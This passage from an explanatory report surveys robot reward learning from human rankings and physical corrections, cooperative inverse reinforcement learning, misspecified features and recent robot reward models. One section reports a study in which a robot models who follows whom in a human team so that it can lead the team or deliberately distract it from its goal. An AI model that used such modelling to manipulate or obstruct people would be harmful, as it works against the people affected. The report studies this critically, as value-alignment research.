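Myers and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose M, the number of reward functions, in advance, that each learned reward function may be ambiguous, and that long rankings may take people too much time. Choosing M may be the least serious of these limits. In a simulation with five reward functions, assuming three or seven did not do significantly worse than assuming five, although assuming one did. That simulation used rankings of six items, for which the theorem covers only two reward functions,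 so the method can be useful outside the guarantee. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) estimates the number of groups from the data, using both rankings and ratings. It also notes that rankings demand a lot of mental effort.

### Rankings and corrections as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes rankings, pushes on a robot's arm, and many other kinds of feedback in the same way, as noisily rational choices from a set of options. Interpreting any feedback requires knowing what else the person could have done and which trajectory each option stands for.

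For a comparison, the options are simply the two trajectories on the screen, and each stands for itself. Jeon and colleagues don't discuss rankings separately, but the Plackett–Luce model turns a ranking into several such choices. For a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have made, and each push stands for the trajectory it would produce by bending the robot's plan.

| | Comparison | Ranking of six | Correction |
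|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Two trajectories | 720 orders of six trajectories | Every possible push |
| What the person does | Watches two trajectories, picks one | Watches six, makes five choices | Watches the robot, moves it by hand |
| When | Before or between tasks | Before or between tasks | During the task |

When a person corrects a robot, they search through a large set of unseen options on its behalf, so a single push can rule out many reward functions at once. But the robot has to guess what the set contains, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions. Li and Canberk's method can be described as replacing separate choices among single pushes with one choice among whole series of pushes. The formula that Jeon and colleagues suggest for combining several pieces of feedback assumes that the pieces are independent, which fails with the grocery bag.

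Comparisons reveal nothing about features that the options share. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, two paths across a room end at the same goal, so a person's choice between them shows whether they mind the robot crossing the rug but not whether they care about the goal.

The time that different kinds of feedback take from people is harder to compare. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could consider this time when deciding what kind of feedback to ask for, but they don't measure it. In their simulations, which didn't account for it, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. One practical advantage of rankings is that people can give them from videos, without standing next to a robot.

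### Comparisons in current robot reward models

Recent robot reward models use comparisons on a much larger scale, but people no longer make most of the judgements. In *Robometer* (2026), Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, including Bıyık, trained a vision-language model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robots and human demonstrators. Given a video and an instruction, Robometer estimates how much of the task is complete at each moment. During training, it also predicts which of two videos shows the task done better.

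The comparisons make it possible to learn from failures. Nobody can easily say whether a robot that dropped a cup halfway was 30% or 60% finished, but it clearly did worse than one that put the cup on the table. Liang and colleagues generate such pairs automatically by matching a success with a failure, a video of the right task with a video of the wrong one, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards.

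They then tested how well the model's scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. In scenes outside the training data, a model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. In a test on a real robot, practising with Robometer's rewards increased the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward, a rival model that grades attempts from 1 to 5.

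Liang and colleagues also describe two methods from 2025 that generate comparisons automatically. One uses a vision-language model to compare images, and the other ranks the action with the smaller error higher. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) combines comparisons with grades from 1 to 5. Its pairwise labels agreed with human judgement better than the grades did, so the method adjusts any grades that contradict them.

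These models use comparisons for a different purpose than Myers and colleagues do. Nearly all of Robometer's pairs follow one standard, whether the robot did what the instruction said, so the model has no disagreement between people to discover. It would learn that the banana should end up on a shelf, but not that two members of a household prefer different shelves.

Even by that single standard, ranking whole attempts is easier than judging them moment by moment. A different group, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. The best systems ranked complete attempts well enough to select or filter them. But their moment-by-moment scores followed how far along the attempt was more closely than the actual state of the task. No system flagged cases where the camera had missed the decisive view.

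## How does this work relate to value alignment?

Li's work addresses part of the value alignment problem, but Li does not describe it that way. The corrections paper never mentions value alignment or the risks of AI. In the dissertation, Li presents the work as a study of adaptation. For instance, hospital robots may have to adapt to patients with different physical and cognitive abilities, and robots in a collapsed building have to coordinate with rescue teams. Li concludes by calling for better models of how people change and for methods that need less data. Li seems to have made no public statement on value alignment or AI risk, so it is unknown whether Li saw the work as contributing to research on either.

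### The funding

The funding for the corrections paper has a closer connection to AI safety. Li and Canberk thank the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, and two US government funders. They don't specify the institute's grant, but it is probably one that Sadigh received in 2018. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists Sadigh's $250,000 among ten grants that Elon Musk paid for. Sadigh said at the time that the goal was to learn models of people's preferences, which could help artificial general intelligence interact with people safely.

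The details fit the rankings paper better than Li's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023), Sadigh planned to learn a mixture of reward functions by asking different people for comparisons. She also planned to study how robust such models are, since people in safety-critical situations often behave in ways that a learned reward function doesn't easily explain.

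Sadigh also led a seminar on AI safety at Stanford, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $6,500 in January 2020 (*Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar*). These are a supervisor's connections and only weak evidence of Li's own views.

### Value alignment as a game

The formal connection is stronger. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a parameter θ. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to learn more from the person's actions.

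Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with this approach. First, a robot that simply adopted the reward function of someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Their game avoids this because the robot's payoff is the person's reward. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it, since the learner never finds out where the spare coffee is.

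One of their examples, about office supplies, shows how a person can gain by teaching a robot. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But after seeing two staples, the robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

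In this game, physical corrections are moves by the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot needs only the current state and its beliefs about θ to play optimally. Li and Canberk's robot updates such beliefs after every push, so it keeps the information it needs from past corrections.

The method leaves out teaching. In Li and Canberk's formula, the person gains nothing from what the robot learns, so the robot responds to a fixed model of the person rather than solving the whole game. Others can draw this connection to the 2016 paper, but Li and Canberk don't cite the paper or claim the connection themselves.

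Solving the whole game is difficult even in small worlds. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable. In a cooking task with three ingredients, a person who taught and a robot that expected to be taught did better than they did with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The paper still describes value alignment in the continuous, high-dimensional real world as far off.

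### When the robot lacks the right feature

Every candidate on Li and Canberk's list is a set of weights for features that an engineer chose, but someone may push the robot for a reason that none of those features captures. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table. Because the push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, the robot learns to stay close to the table.

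Bayes' rule doesn't protect the robot when none of its candidate objectives explains the person's behavior, because it only compares the candidates with each other. Suppose a series of pushes fits two candidates so poorly that the likelihoods are e⁻⁸ and e⁻¹⁰. If the candidates started out equally probable, the robot gives the first one a probability of 88%, although neither explains what the person did.

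Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way of changing the features that the robot knows about. If u is the actual push, the robot calculates u\*, the weakest push that would have produced the same feature values, and then

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table pushes it straight down, so the difference is small and β̂ is large. Someone who pushes it mostly sideways and lowers it by accident has spent far more effort than necessary, so β̂ is small. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and learns less when this probability is low.

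Twelve people tried this check with a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The check brought the robot's motion significantly closer to the desired one when the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct, but made no significant difference when the robot had it. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the check. They didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because the check only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing.

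Bobu, Bajcsy and others developed the idea further in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their robot estimates θ together with β, which represents how well its model explains the person's behaviour. The robot can infer only the product of the two from behaviour, because someone with weights (−1, −1) and a β of 2 makes the same choices as someone with weights (−2, −2) and a β of 1. The researchers therefore set the length of θ to 1. If β is low for every θ, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the push and carry on.

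Ignoring a push can be dangerous. If the missing feature is distance from people, the robot will ignore a push that someone used to keep it away. Asking the person is safer, and Li and Canberk's robot could do it with little extra work. It already calculates how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible series under each candidate, so a large shortfall for all of them would suggest that something is missing. Li and Canberk cite the 2020 paper but don't add such a check.

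Another answer is to stop choosing features by hand, as Mehta and Losey did with their neural networks. This makes the robot less likely to lack the right feature, but Bobu and colleagues argue that any model will eventually fail to capture the reasons for some human actions. They also doubt that a robot can generally learn a missing feature from a single correction.

### When preferences change

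Li concedes in the dissertation's conclusions that most of the work on adapting to people assumes fixed preferences, although people are highly adaptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same assumption, since θ is static in their game.

This is reasonable for a single bag of groceries, because few people change their minds about squashed food within a minute. It matters more if a robot keeps its beliefs from one day to the next. In the earlier example of the mug and the laptop, each detour multiplies the odds that the person cares about the laptop by e, or about 2.7. If the person takes ten detours and then stops caring, they will have to choose the direct route ten times before the robot is back at even odds. Giving old evidence less weight would shorten the delay, but the robot would also forget preferences that hadn't changed.

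Deciding what the robot should do is harder when the robot itself changes the person's preferences. Someone may come to prefer a route only because the robot always takes it. A game with a static θ can't determine whether the robot should serve the old preference or the new one.

### When people don't push as expected

The noisily rational model allows for mistakes but assumes people make big ones less often than small ones. Li writes that the model is popular because it is simple, and cites alternatives from psychology and economics that describe how people decide under risk, time pressure or limited mental resources.

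People may also depart from the model because they are trying to help. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person in the cooperative game has an incentive to behave informatively, because a better-informed robot is more useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a simple navigation task that has two areas of high reward. A demonstration that pointed out both areas gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function than an efficient demonstration, which taught it little besides where the highest reward was.

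If a person exaggerates a push to make a point, Li and Canberk's method could infer the wrong objective, since it lowers the probability of any candidate under which a gentler push would have been enough, and one of those may be correct. Estimating β helps with people who are erratic, but less with people who consistently depart from the model's assumptions.

The best defence of the model is that it can work well without being exactly right. Li and Canberk's robot usually identified the correct candidate, even though the participants surely didn't push optimally. But the researchers had asked them to try to do so, so the result is little evidence about people who are teaching or testing the robot, or just annoyed with it.

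### Leading and distracting a team

*Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* is about a robot steering people, whereas the corrections paper is about people steering robots. Minae Kwon and Li were joint first authors of the 2019 version, which they presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. In the motivating example, a rescue team is heading for one island, but a drone has information that another would be a better choice. The drone can't talk to the team, so it has to lead them through its movements.

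To do this, it has to identify who is following whom. The researchers recorded 186 browser games in which pairs of people moved toward an assigned leader, either the other player or a fixed goal, and generated thousands of simulated games. A neural network learned from the players' movements to estimate leadership scores w(i, j), the probability that person i is following j.

The robot calculates these scores for every pair and keeps the highest one for each person. Suppose Ana follows Ben with probability 0.6 and the red goal with probability 0.3. The robot draws an arrow from Ana to Ben, unless Ben is already following Ana. In that case the arrow would close a loop, so the robot uses Ana's next-highest score. The arrows form the leader-follower graph. If Ben's arrow points to the red goal, the robot infers that Ana is heading there too.

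The graph is built from pairs, so the robot can use it for teams larger than those in the training data, though less accurately. After training on three simulated players, it identified the correct leader 63% of the time in games with three real people, compared with 29% for random guessing. With five simulated players, the figures were 50% and 19%.

For each move it could make, the robot then predicts what the graph will look like a few steps later, assuming that everyone else keeps going at the same velocity. It chooses the move that maximizes its objective. If L is the person with the most followers, the two main objectives are:

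- To lead the team to the best goal: w(L, best goal)
- To distract the team from its goal: w(L, robot) − w(L, team's goal)

The researchers also tried a version that targets the nearest person instead of L. They tested both versions on simulated people, who moved partly toward a goal and partly toward the centre of the crowd. The robot could move five times as far per step as they could. The table gives the results for one robot and three simulated people, when two people had to reach a goal together to capture it.

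| Robot's strategy | Leading: success with 2, 3 and 4 goals | Distracting: average game length with 2, 3 and 4 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, nearest person | 59%, 38%, 29% | 305, 289, 343 steps |
| Graph, most influential person | 57%, 36%, 32% | 286, 220, 302 steps |
| No graph: go to the best goal, or block one person | 60%, 42%, 28% | 231, 226, 318 steps |
| Random moves | 55%, 35%, 24% | 209, 206, 295 steps |

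The graph was more useful for distracting people than for leading them. With two or three goals, the robot led the team best by going to the right place and waiting. With four to six goals, a graph strategy did better, but by at most four games in a hundred, which could easily be chance. In the distraction task, one of the two graph strategies always produced the longest games, and it was usually the one that targeted the nearest person. Finding the most influential person, the main reason to build a graph of the whole team, therefore added little.

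Real people played against the robot only in a related game, in which players form a chain and each tries to catch the next. The robot had to work out who was at the top of the chain and catch that person. In six games with three people, it spent an average of 231 time steps in contact with its target, compared with 137 when it moved toward the centre of the group and 7 when it moved at random. When five people played, some who weren't neighbours in the chain formed alliances, which a model built from pairs has trouble with.

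The robot used the same graph and planning method to help a team as to obstruct it, and only the objective was different. Li mentions both rescue robots that guide people to survivors and military drones that pose as enemy drones to keep the enemy from its goal. The shared method matters for value alignment because a better model of people makes a robot better at pursuing whatever objective it has. The team study's results were modest, so it is better evidence for this general point than for robots' ability to manipulate teams. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the person's reward into the robot's payoff, but in the team study the engineer chooses the objective, and the robot never learns what the people want.

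Later work on leading people has focused on one person at a time. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), a follower picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, and a leader plans on the assumption that the other player will do this. The robot uses this model to predict how a person will respond, and allows for both of them trying to lead. The robot in *LeadVLA* (2026) guides a particular person along a route and adapts its movements to theirs. It worked in unfamiliar real places without further training, but still fell well short of human performance when other people got in the way and it was unclear whom it should be leading.

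### Larger reward models

Li and Canberk's grocery experiment used four hand-chosen features. Robometer, the 2026 reward model described earlier, needs none, which largely solves the problem of missing features. But it is weak evidence that learning from human feedback scales, because most of its comparisons didn't come from people. It also learned mainly to judge whether a robot followed an instruction, so someone who wants their groceries intact would have to say so in the instruction, which reward learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

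Such models may also be poorly suited to corrections. To learn from a push halfway through a task, a robot needs to judge the state of the task at that moment, and even the best systems in the 2026 test described earlier were weak at this.

Language model developers use human judgements on a large scale. They commonly ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to the choices, using the same exponential formula as the noisily rational model. They don't have to choose features either. But if they fit a single, fixed reward function, they still treat disagreements and changes of mind as noise, however much data they collect.
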